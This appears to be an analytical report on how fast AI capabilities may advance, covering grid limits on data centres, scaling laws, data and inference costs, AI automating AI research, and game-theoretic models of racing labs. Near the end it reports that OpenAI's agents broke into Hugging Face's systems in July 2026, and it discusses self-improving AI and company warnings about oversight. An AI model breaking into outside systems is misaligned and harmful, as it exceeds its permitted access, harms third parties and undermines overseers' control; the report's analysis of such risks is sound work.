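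Texas could affect far more computing power than these towns. On 3 August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, stopped new data centres from connecting to the main grid until regulators had audited them. Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reports that more than 1,800 projects were waiting to connect, though the pause exempted sites with their own power. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott in November, has pledged to go further by banning all data-centre approvals until the legislature passes laws to protect residents, according to CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*.

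She takes office on 19 January 2027 and can probably extend the pause without the legislature. She would need lawmakers' support to end the industry's tax breaks or give communities more say, and Republicans still control the state Senate (Texas Public Radio, *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers*, 2026). The legislative session runs until May, so the pause could last for months, or longer if the two chambers can't agree.

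The effect on AI depends mostly on whether she also stops projects that already have permits. Zeitlin reports that one investor pointed to an interview in which she said she would not. If she doesn't, the 25 gigawatts under construction and another 4.6 gigawatts with permits could go ahead. A large site takes about two years to build, so a ban on new permits in early 2027 would mainly reduce the capacity due to open from 2029 onward.

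Spending more is less effective at winning over voters than at relieving a shortage of electricity. *Midterm rout for data centers* (Mother Jones, 2026) cites an opposition group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to one. The companies and their allies still lost almost everywhere. Developers can still build in friendlier states or abroad, or offer to pay for local power lines, but a new site means new negotiations and more delay.

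### Diminishing returns to compute

Even with enough chips and power, each improvement takes more compute than the last. Scaling laws often have the form of a power law:

error = *k* × *C*^(−*α*)

Here *C* is training compute, and *k* and *α* are constants. Suppose *α* is 0.1 and a model gets 8 per cent of a set of questions wrong. Halving the error rate to 4 per cent takes 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much compute. Each further halving takes another factor of about 1,000, so reaching 2 per cent takes about a million times the original compute.

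In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, notes that pretraining compute grew about 100-fold with each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4. With the same chips and methods, the next two such steps after a $100 million run would cost $10 billion and $1 trillion.

Progress can still be steady if compute grows exponentially. The table shows how long another hundredfold increase in compute takes at different growth rates, ignoring improvements in methods.

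| Growth in training compute per year | Years for a hundredfold step |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 2.9 |
| 4 times | 3.3 |
| 2.5 times | 5.0 |
| 1.5 times | 11.4 |

Diminishing returns have held throughout the recent period of fast progress, so they alone don't predict a slowdown. But they make progress depend on compute continuing to multiply, which gets harder as the spending required grows. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, they can keep growing their compute at the present rate only if total chip production accelerates. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects this to require "dramatic economic changes".

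### Data and training tasks

Larger models also need more data. In 2024 the largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens, while the searchable web held about 500 trillion, roughly 30 times as much. Developers usually get the best results by increasing a model's size and its data together. Training a model 30 times as large on 30 times as much data takes 900 times as much compute. If compute grew fourfold a year, developers would run out of ordinary web text in about five years. At the current fivefold rate, it would take just over four years, until around the end of 2028.

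Even large payments to publishers would add little new human writing to what is already on the web. Developers can use other data instead, such as images and video, which Epoch AI estimated could add about as much usable material as text. Models can also generate training data, though Epoch AI roughly calculated that this would double the compute needed for a training run. If compute grows fourfold a year, that would mean a six-month delay. But models that learn from too much machine-written text can get worse, and as of 2024 nobody had shown that the method worked for pretraining frontier models.

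For reinforcement learning, developers need realistic tasks with checkable results. Outside programming and mathematics, checking is slow because an expert has to judge each business plan or research proposal. Companies can hire experts to write and grade tasks, so money helps more here than with web text. But spending more helps less when it takes months to find out whether a business plan worked.

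Reinforcement learning also gives a model less to learn from per unit of compute than predicting the next token does. Ord estimates that it gives less than a ten-thousandth as much. The shortage of good tasks will probably slow progress most in jobs that need judgement, where agents already do badly.

### The cost of running models for longer

Developers can improve reasoning models by giving them more reinforcement learning before release or by letting them write out more reasoning before they answer. The second method increases the cost of inference (running the finished model). Ord compares the two in OpenAI's published results for o1 on a mathematics exam. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, reinforcement learning needs a 10,000-fold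 increase to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference.

At first this hardly mattered, because reinforcement learning used so little compute. When it uses 1 per cent as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9 per cent. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought in October 2025 that the leading companies were close to that point. He estimates that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would then need about a million times as much compute, which is impossible for the foreseeable future.

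That leaves longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord divides the cost of an AI agent's work by the hours a skilled person would need. On METR's data, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, as much as a human software engineer, for two-hour tasks. The older o3 cost about $350 an hour at the limit of its ability. Ord concludes that rising spending on inference explains part of METR's trend, and that practical use will therefore fall further behind it. He calls this moderate evidence, because he had data for few models and some prices were estimates.

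Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges that new capabilities can be expensive but argues that they don't stay so. It estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, as chips improve and smaller models learn from larger ones. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its price per token was higher, so the cost fell about threefold, equivalent to fivefold in a year.

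Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the compute numbers from its chart, so Ord had to estimate the slopes by eye, and better training methods have more than doubled the slope in smaller experiments. Epoch AI's own cost trend has weaknesses too, because small models that imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and can be less dependable elsewhere.

If costs fall fivefold a year, an agent like o3 that costs $350 an hour becomes cheaper than a $120-an-hour engineer in about eight months. But the delay grows if each new capability starts out more expensive than the last. If the initial hourly cost triples every year, affordable AI advances at about 60 per cent of the speed of the best AI, even with Epoch AI's fivefold reductions. Ord could therefore be right that practical use will fall behind, even if Epoch AI is also right that no particular capability stays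 expensive for long.

The fast progress of 2026 doesn't settle whether progress will slow. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from early that year, Ord expected only "a bit of slowdown" and said METR's time horizons might not show it, because they take little account of cost. Data on the hourly cost of the best agents since then would test this better than another rise in their time horizons.

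### Are language models the wrong route?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that large language models can't reach human-level intelligence, however much compute they use. One of his arguments is that mistakes accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of sending the answer irreversibly wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in 1,000, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37 per cent of the time, but a 10,000-token answer almost never is.

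Later evidence has weakened this argument. If the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, the best models' 50 per cent time horizon has grown nearly 700-fold since GPT-4. Either the models now make far fewer fatal mistakes at each step, or they can now detect and correct them. In both cases, the formula hasn't imposed a fixed limit. Sceptics also have to explain OpenAI's claimed solutions to hundreds of open mathematical questions, though some of the solutions may contain errors.

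LeCun's other main argument is that models learn too little about the physical world from text. He favours systems that learn from data such as video to predict what will happen next, including the consequences of their own actions, and use those predictions to plan. Progress on programming and mathematics benchmarks can't refute his argument, because those benchmarks don't test understanding of the physical world. If he is right, a ministry preparing for robots in care homes may have many more years than it would expect from the software trends, but an agency defending computer networks would have no extra time.

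## Could AI that does AI research keep progress accelerating?

Shortages of chips, power and data would matter less if AI systems could quickly find methods that need less of all three. They might do so through the research loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research again. This loop is also called recursive self-improvement, but people use that term for very different things. Some apply it to any technology that helps improve itself. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic uses it to mean AI systems that autonomously design, build and train their own successors.

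### Why companies want to automate research

Automated research could be much cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. Good researchers are also scarce, but a company with spare chips can start another copy of an AI agent in minutes.

The larger incentive to automate research is a lead over rivals. If better models make research faster, the company with the best model also improves fastest, so a small lead can grow. IFP, an American think tank, warns that the leading company's internal models could pull further ahead of those available to the public, which might give the company a great deal of economic power. A company that distrusts its rivals therefore has a reason to automate research even if it would prefer that nobody did.

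Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "closing the loop" to mean a future stage in which agents can build and train models. Mowshowitz, paraphrasing Anthropic's October prospectus, calls this the company's core business plan and writes that the company says it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

Anthropic also described the plan to investors as a risk. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a warning that models could pass on flaws to later models in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate". According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, it also warned that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Anthropic has a commercial reason to automate as much research as possible, but UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports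 that, in an amended filing, the company said it doesn't currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to create new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

### When a research loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if a company added no more researchers or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, fully automating AI research doesn't necessarily lead to it, because automated researchers can also run out of easy ideas or of chips for their experiments. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

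Their basic model has four main variables:

- *L*, the number of human researchers
- *A*, algorithmic efficiency
- *T*, training compute
- *C*, the capability of the resulting AI

People and AI systems discover better methods, which raise *A*. Together, *A* and *T* determine *C*. Discoveries feed back into research in two ways. Earlier discoveries can directly make the next one easier or harder. Better methods also produce a more capable model, which then helps to find further methods. The paper calls this second path the core loop.

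Economists measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. To get the strength of a path, they multiply the elasticities along it. Acceleration sustains itself when the two paths add up to more than 1:

*x* + *y* × *z* > 1

Here *x* is the effect of existing methods on the rate of discovery, *y* is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and *z* is the effect of better methods on capability. The threshold is 1 because when methods are 1 per cent better, discoveries must add 1 per cent more to them to keep the percentage growth rate the same. Without help from AI, most fields fall short of that threshold. In fields from farming to semiconductors, *x* has been well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research.

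The table shows two invented cases. In both, *x* is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. The core loop, *y* × *z*, is 0.2 in one case and 0.8 in the other. Each later doubling takes 2^(1 − total) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of algorithmic efficiency | Loop dies out (total 0.7) | Loop compounds (total 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 14.8 months | 9.7 months |
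| Third | 18.2 months | 7.9 months |
| Fifth | 27.6 months | 5.2 months |
| Tenth | 78 months | 1.8 months |
| All ten together | about 30 years | under 5 years |

The two cases would look almost the same in the first year. In the second case, any number of doublings would fit within 64 months, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict mathematical sense. In practice, the elasticities would change long before then. Cunningham and colleagues think temporary "growth spurts" are likely.

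Both cases hold staff and computing power fixed. AI companies are adding a lot of both, so progress can stay fast even if the loop would die out by itself. Such a loop can also make progress permanently faster. In the first case, each gain in capability eventually leads to a second gain 0.4 times as large (0.2 divided by 1 − 0.5), then a third 0.16 times as large as the first, and so on. The gains add up to 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the original gain. If staff and computing power keep growing at their old rates, progress settles at about 1.7 times its old pace and stops accelerating.

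### Is the loop strong enough yet?

To compare the model with real data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the loop's strength as a product of three numbers, which again has to exceed 1:

strength = return to research × gain in research per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort each seem to have roughly tripled every year. The last number, the ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of *e*, is about 6.5. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if each extra ECI point makes research about 15 per cent more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

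Nobody has measured that gain well. The paper makes a rough estimate by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when AI gave engineers little clear help, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compound gain of 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold. The paper concludes that the loop probably doesn't sustain itself yet but is getting stronger.

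Even 9 per cent is probably too high, because staff time is only one input to research and, according to the paper, staff very likely overestimated their productivity. If salaries are a third of research costs, and an input's share of costs measures its influence (a common assumption in economics, and one the paper uses), making staff four times as productive multiplies research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The next table shows what different gains imply. The last column applies the series above, assuming the strength stays constant and other inputs keep growing at the same rates.

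| Total gain in research productivity over the 16 points | Strength of the loop | Eventual pace compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 0.19 | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| Roughly 10 times or more | About 1 or more | Keeps rising |

METR's finding that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is consistent with a loop too weak to sustain itself. If the loop explained the whole speed-up, and the pace had settled, its strength would be about 0.47. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to strengths of 0.23 to 0.67. However, a loop that had just become strong enough to sustain itself could also have produced a 1.9-fold speed-up on its way to a larger one. Telling these apart would require seeing whether Anthropic's pace keeps rising while its staff and computing power grow at their old rates.

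The conclusion that the loop is too weak also depends on an uncertain estimate. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one estimate in the paper suggests, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1. The threshold then falls to roughly 7 per cent a point, so a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster too, which would lower the return and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

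An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first 12 points made research 1.5 times as productive and the last four brought the total to four times. Each of the last four would then have raised productivity by about 28 per cent, nearly twice the threshold. This pattern is plausible because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The paper is therefore good evidence that the loop was too weak on average up to mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the newest models.

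### How money strengthens the loop

Cunningham and colleagues also add the investment loop to their model. Revenue from more capable AI can pay for larger training runs, more data, more experiments and more copies of the AI researchers. The strengths of these paths add to the strength of the research loop, so the total can pass 1 even if each path is too weak to do so by itself.

They haven't yet estimated this version, and they left money out of their calculation partly because its effects are slower. The revenue figures discussed earlier allow a rough estimate. A typical AI company's revenue seems to rise by about 0.4 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in effective compute. In the extended model, that number is also the strength of the path from revenue to larger training runs. Adding it to the generous estimate of 0.56 for the research loop gives a total close to 1. The leading developer's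 revenue has risen by about 1 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in effective compute, so its total would be well over 1.

These totals are probably too high, because part of the revenue growth came from other causes, such as using more chips to serve customers. The formula also assumes that companies can turn revenue into computing power without pushing up its price. One company can get more chips by outbidding its rivals, but the industry as a whole can't quickly get more, because memory factories take years to build. Still, the calculation suggests that a research loop too weak to sustain itself could keep going with enough outside money, at least until chips ran short. It could also weaken considerably if investors withdrew.

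### What companies measure

The best-known figures on research automation come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which each calculated their own. The table draws on *When AI builds itself*, the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, and two September 2026 posts: Anthropic's on measuring the pace of AI development, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration*.

| Measure | What it counts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
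| Merged code (Anthropic) | Share of the code added to the company's codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Code per engineer (Anthropic) | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 |
| Training-code test (Anthropic) | How much faster Claude can make code that trains a model | From about 3 times (May 2025) to 52 times (April 2026) |
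| R&D Automation Index (Anthropic) | Share of AI research work that Claude "leads" under human supervision | From under 1% (February 2026) to 26% (August 2026) |
| "Automated research intern" (OpenAI) | Ability to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached this level |

The first two measures count code, regardless of who decided what to write. The R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring who does the research, but it depends on what counts as leading a piece of work, and Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. OpenAI's "intern" is a level of ability, so it doesn't directly measure how much faster research has become. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities.

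Companies have a commercial interest in these numbers because impressive figures attract investors and staff. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech quoted by Scientific American, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he saw no cause for concern and expected progress to continue, possibly faster. The figures may still be right, but both objections are good reasons for outsiders to check them.

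Self-reports can be badly wrong even when people have no commercial reason to exaggerate. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced open-source programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's AI, but the experiment is a good reason to distrust Anthropic's fourfold estimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 estimated their own gain at only 1.4 to 2 times.

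### How more code can mean little extra progress

Lines of code are a poor measure of research. An engineer with a coding agent may write longer programs, add more tests or build tools that nobody had time for before. Some of that code is useful, but discoveries rarely increase eightfold when lines of code do.

Coding is also only part of the work. Suppose it takes up 40 per cent of a research project, and the rest goes on choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the project takes 65 per cent as long, so research is about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would be only 1.7 times as fast. A team might respond by running more experiments, but it would need more chips to do so, because most of a frontier developer's research compute already goes on experiments and other training that never reaches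 a public model.

The training-code test has a similar limitation. A program can run 52 times as fast only if the original wasted about 98 per cent of its time. Companies' real training systems probably have much less room for improvement, because engineers have already spent years tuning them. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, which engineers can at most double.

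The total gain can be small even when one step improves 52-fold. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute. If AI makes one of them 52 times as efficient, total compute falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/52, or about 0.51, so the whole process is slightly less than twice as efficient. Further work on the same step then saves almost no compute. Progress could therefore speed up for a while and then slow, unless AI starts improving the other step too.

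Much apparent algorithmic progress may actually be progress in data, according to an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that Cunningham and colleagues discuss. Better filtering of web text seems to give a one-off gain, but developers could keep producing new tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI could help design them. If Millidge is right, the research loop depends heavily on how well AI can create training tasks, and much less on how quickly it can rewrite code.

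### Can AI do the hard parts of research?

An AI researcher needs to carry out experiments and also judge which ones are worthwhile, a skill researchers call "taste". Anthropic compared its staff's research decisions with Claude's. The models it released in 2025 made the better decision half the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time, and people did better in about a third of cases.

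AI has done better on whole projects with a clear measure of success. IFP describes one in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. Each side had five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97 per cent, and the researchers by 23 per cent.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports much worse results when experts judged the finished work. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

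Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and both companies have since released better models. But the agents' failures fit METR's other results, which show that AI does worse on work that a person judges as a whole than on work with a score it can improve. Much useful research can be scored, for example by how much computing power a training run needs. The loop could therefore become strong in those areas while people still choose the direction of research.

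Naam's criticism concerns everyday reliability. In his September 2026 article *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, he interpreted OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as showing no improvement. He later estimated that the agents could complete 16-minute tasks with 80 per cent reliability, which fits that interpretation. But their unaided success on two- to four-hour tasks doubled from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October.

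An example shows how much that improvement helps. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take her 2.8 hours. She needs half an hour to check the result, and if it is wrong she does the task herself. An agent that succeeds 23 per cent of the time makes her only about 5 per cent faster, while one that succeeds 46 per cent of the time makes her about 40 per cent faster. Doubling the success rate thus increases the speed gain more than sixfold, which supports the view that the loop is getting stronger. However, even a perfect agent would make her only about 5.6 times as fast on such tasks, because she would still spend half an hour checking each one. Handing over longer tasks, or using AI to check results, could raise that limit.

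### Has faster research produced faster progress?

The clearest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development would be a lasting rise in the rate at which its capabilities improve. In August 2026, according to IFP, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up, although Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend. After an investigation in October, METR largely supported Anthropic's claim and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. METR's findings are better evidence than Anthropic's own counts of code, because METR is an outside organisation and examined the pace of improvement directly.

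Anthropic has been more cautious. UA.News reports that the company had not found any of its current models to exceed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the earlier pace, but was still evaluating the data. Anthropic also admitted that it had sometimes been slow to recognise a significant acceleration and might miss one in future. METR's central estimate of 1.9 times is just below a doubling, and its range extends well above it, so a fairly small difference in method could determine whether Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold.

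Even a clear doubling at Anthropic would not show that AI is improving as quickly at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to most of the economy. The research loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but much more slowly at running a hospital or managing a building site. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration more likely than broad acceleration in the near term.

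An AI that is very good at improving algorithms might eventually find ways for AI systems to learn from a few examples or keep learning after release, which could help with almost any job. Until then, AI that greatly speeds up AI research would shorten the time to plan mainly for threats that depend on software, such as cyberattacks. A labour ministry would have more time, though it should watch for signs that the faster progress is spreading to work that is hard to check.

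## Do companies ever have a commercial reason to slow down?

A company that slows down bears most of the losses itself. Its next model comes out later, and some customers may leave for a rival in the meantime. If its caution makes a disaster less likely, its rivals become safer too, without giving anything up.

An invented example shows why this makes restraint difficult. Two companies compete for profits worth 100 in total, and each can race or wait. If both race or both wait, they get 50 each. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a disaster that destroys both companies' profits is 10 per cent if both wait, 20 per cent if one races and 30 per cent if both race. Each payoff in the table is a company's share multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster.

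| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 16, B gets 64 |
| A races | A gets 64, B gets 16 | A gets 35, B gets 35 |

A gets 19 more by racing than by waiting, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 35 each, although they would get 45 each if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If A alone switches to waiting, the risk of disaster falls from 30 to 20 per cent, but A loses 19 and B gains 29.

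### What would make waiting pay

Liability can give a company a commercial reason to wait. Suppose a company that races expects to pay 25 in damages or insurance premiums. Racing alone is then worth 39 and racing together is worth 10, so waiting is better whether or not its rival races. Any expected cost above 19 has this effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the possible disaster is existential, provided the rules are well designed. Because nobody can collect damages from a company that the disaster has destroyed, the rules have to make the company pay beforehand, for example through compulsory insurance.

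Customers who pay for reliability could also make waiting worthwhile. If the slower company's products are more dependable, it might keep 45 per cent of the market against a racing rival instead of 20 per cent. A company would then do slightly better by waiting whatever its rival did, because waiting would be worth 36 rather than 35 if the rival raced, and 45 rather than 44 if the rival waited. For this to hold, the slower company would need to keep at least about 44 per cent of the market.

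Caution can also help a company recruit. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei, who says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei says that after a few candidates did this, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

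A company with a large lead has more reason to wait. Suppose the leader gets 70 per cent of the market if both companies move at the same speed, 75 if it alone races and 65 if it alone waits. With the same risks of disaster, the leader does 3 points better by waiting, whatever the follower does. But the follower does 1 point better by racing, so it keeps going, and the leader's reason to wait disappears as the lead shrinks.

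An enforceable agreement leaves the companies with a choice between 45 each and 35 each. How well it works depends on how quickly they can detect cheating. Suppose they face the choice in the table every quarter for two years, and both return to racing once one catches the other. A company that cheats for one quarter gains 19 and then loses 10 in each of the other seven. If it can hide for three quarters, it gains 57 and loses only 50. (This ignores the temptation to cheat near the end, when rivals have little time left to retaliate.)

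Some people reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of AI, as in the essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in the racer's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. Whether the description fits depends partly on the size of the risk. Suppose the chance of disaster were 50 per cent when one company races and 60 per cent when both do. If the other company waited, racing would be worth 40 and waiting 45. If the other company raced, racing would be worth 20 and waiting 10. Each company would then want to do whatever the other did, so trust could be enough to stop the race.

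Two chief executives have said they would support a joint pause. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes their exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers fit both the prisoner's dilemma and the high-risk case, because in each the companies do better waiting together than racing together. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, each company would also be tempted to break the agreement.

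### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a less capable team can win by choosing a lower safety level. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

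Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with *µ* set to 1.

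| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger in every row. However, more teams can reduce it if ability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own ability. The danger is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, partly because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a strong reason to take risks.

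The model fits today's industry poorly in two ways. In the model, the winner takes everything, but OpenAI and Anthropic both earn tens of billions of dollars a year. The model's teams also choose their safety level only once, while real companies can change course every few weeks.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more companies share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

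When enough companies are racing to build AGI, they keep going even though they expect it to leave them worse off. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Suppose ten equal companies race for a prize of 100, with a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which each loses 60. Each expects to win 5 and lose 30, a net of −25. A company that drops out expects −30 if the others keep racing just as dangerously.

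In this model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of companies. Extra money can make AGI safer when there are few competitors, because they can afford more safety work as well as more speed, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. If only a few companies were racing, a fall in investment could therefore give societies more time but make the eventual AGI less safe.

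Economists disagree about how much one careful company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company credibly commits to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026), rivals slow down only part of the way, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

In Gan's main example, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If they follow a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, it takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half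 their computing power on research, so these numbers are not forecasts. If the scenario is roughly right, the example shows that competition could greatly speed up progress.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and speed up or pause at any time. If the risk of catastrophe is low, they race. If it is high, they can sustain restraint without a government enforcing it, and they can't keep racing forever. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Restraint is harder if a company can hide new capabilities until it releases them, because it can build a lead before its rival responds.

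That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information increases the danger. But the teams in their model can't respond to what they learn. A company today can speed up when it sees a rival cheating, and fear of that response can deter the rival from cheating. Openness is therefore more likely to help today's companies than to hurt them. In *Racing to Ruin*, however, better monitoring can at first make matters worse when companies only partly trust each other, because each prefers to wait until the other has stopped.

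*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that greater danger doesn't stop a race when the winner takes nearly everything. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the company in second place still earns profits, so it has something to protect. The AI business currently looks more like the second case, but it would look more like the first if executives believed that self-improving AI would give one company a permanent lead.

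### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, reports that the 24 February version of the company's safety policy removed this commitment and introduced nonbinding goals and regular risk reports. The newsletter Memorandum agrees that the firm promise had gone, but says Anthropic would still pause if it led the field and there was a material risk of catastrophe. That condition fits the payoff example with a large lead, where only the leader gains by waiting.

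Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". In October the company took a similar position in its prospectus. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in but won't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

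Both leading companies nevertheless stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI's pauses followed a July attack in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The table's dates for OpenAI come from its September post *Path to Astra* and from reports by Axios, the Associated Press and Reuters.

| Company | What it stopped or postponed | For how long | What followed |
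|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on 3 September |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run restarted |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, announced by 25 September | Until it was confident in new safeguards | GPT-6.2 came out in November |
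| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | GPT-6.2 came out in November |
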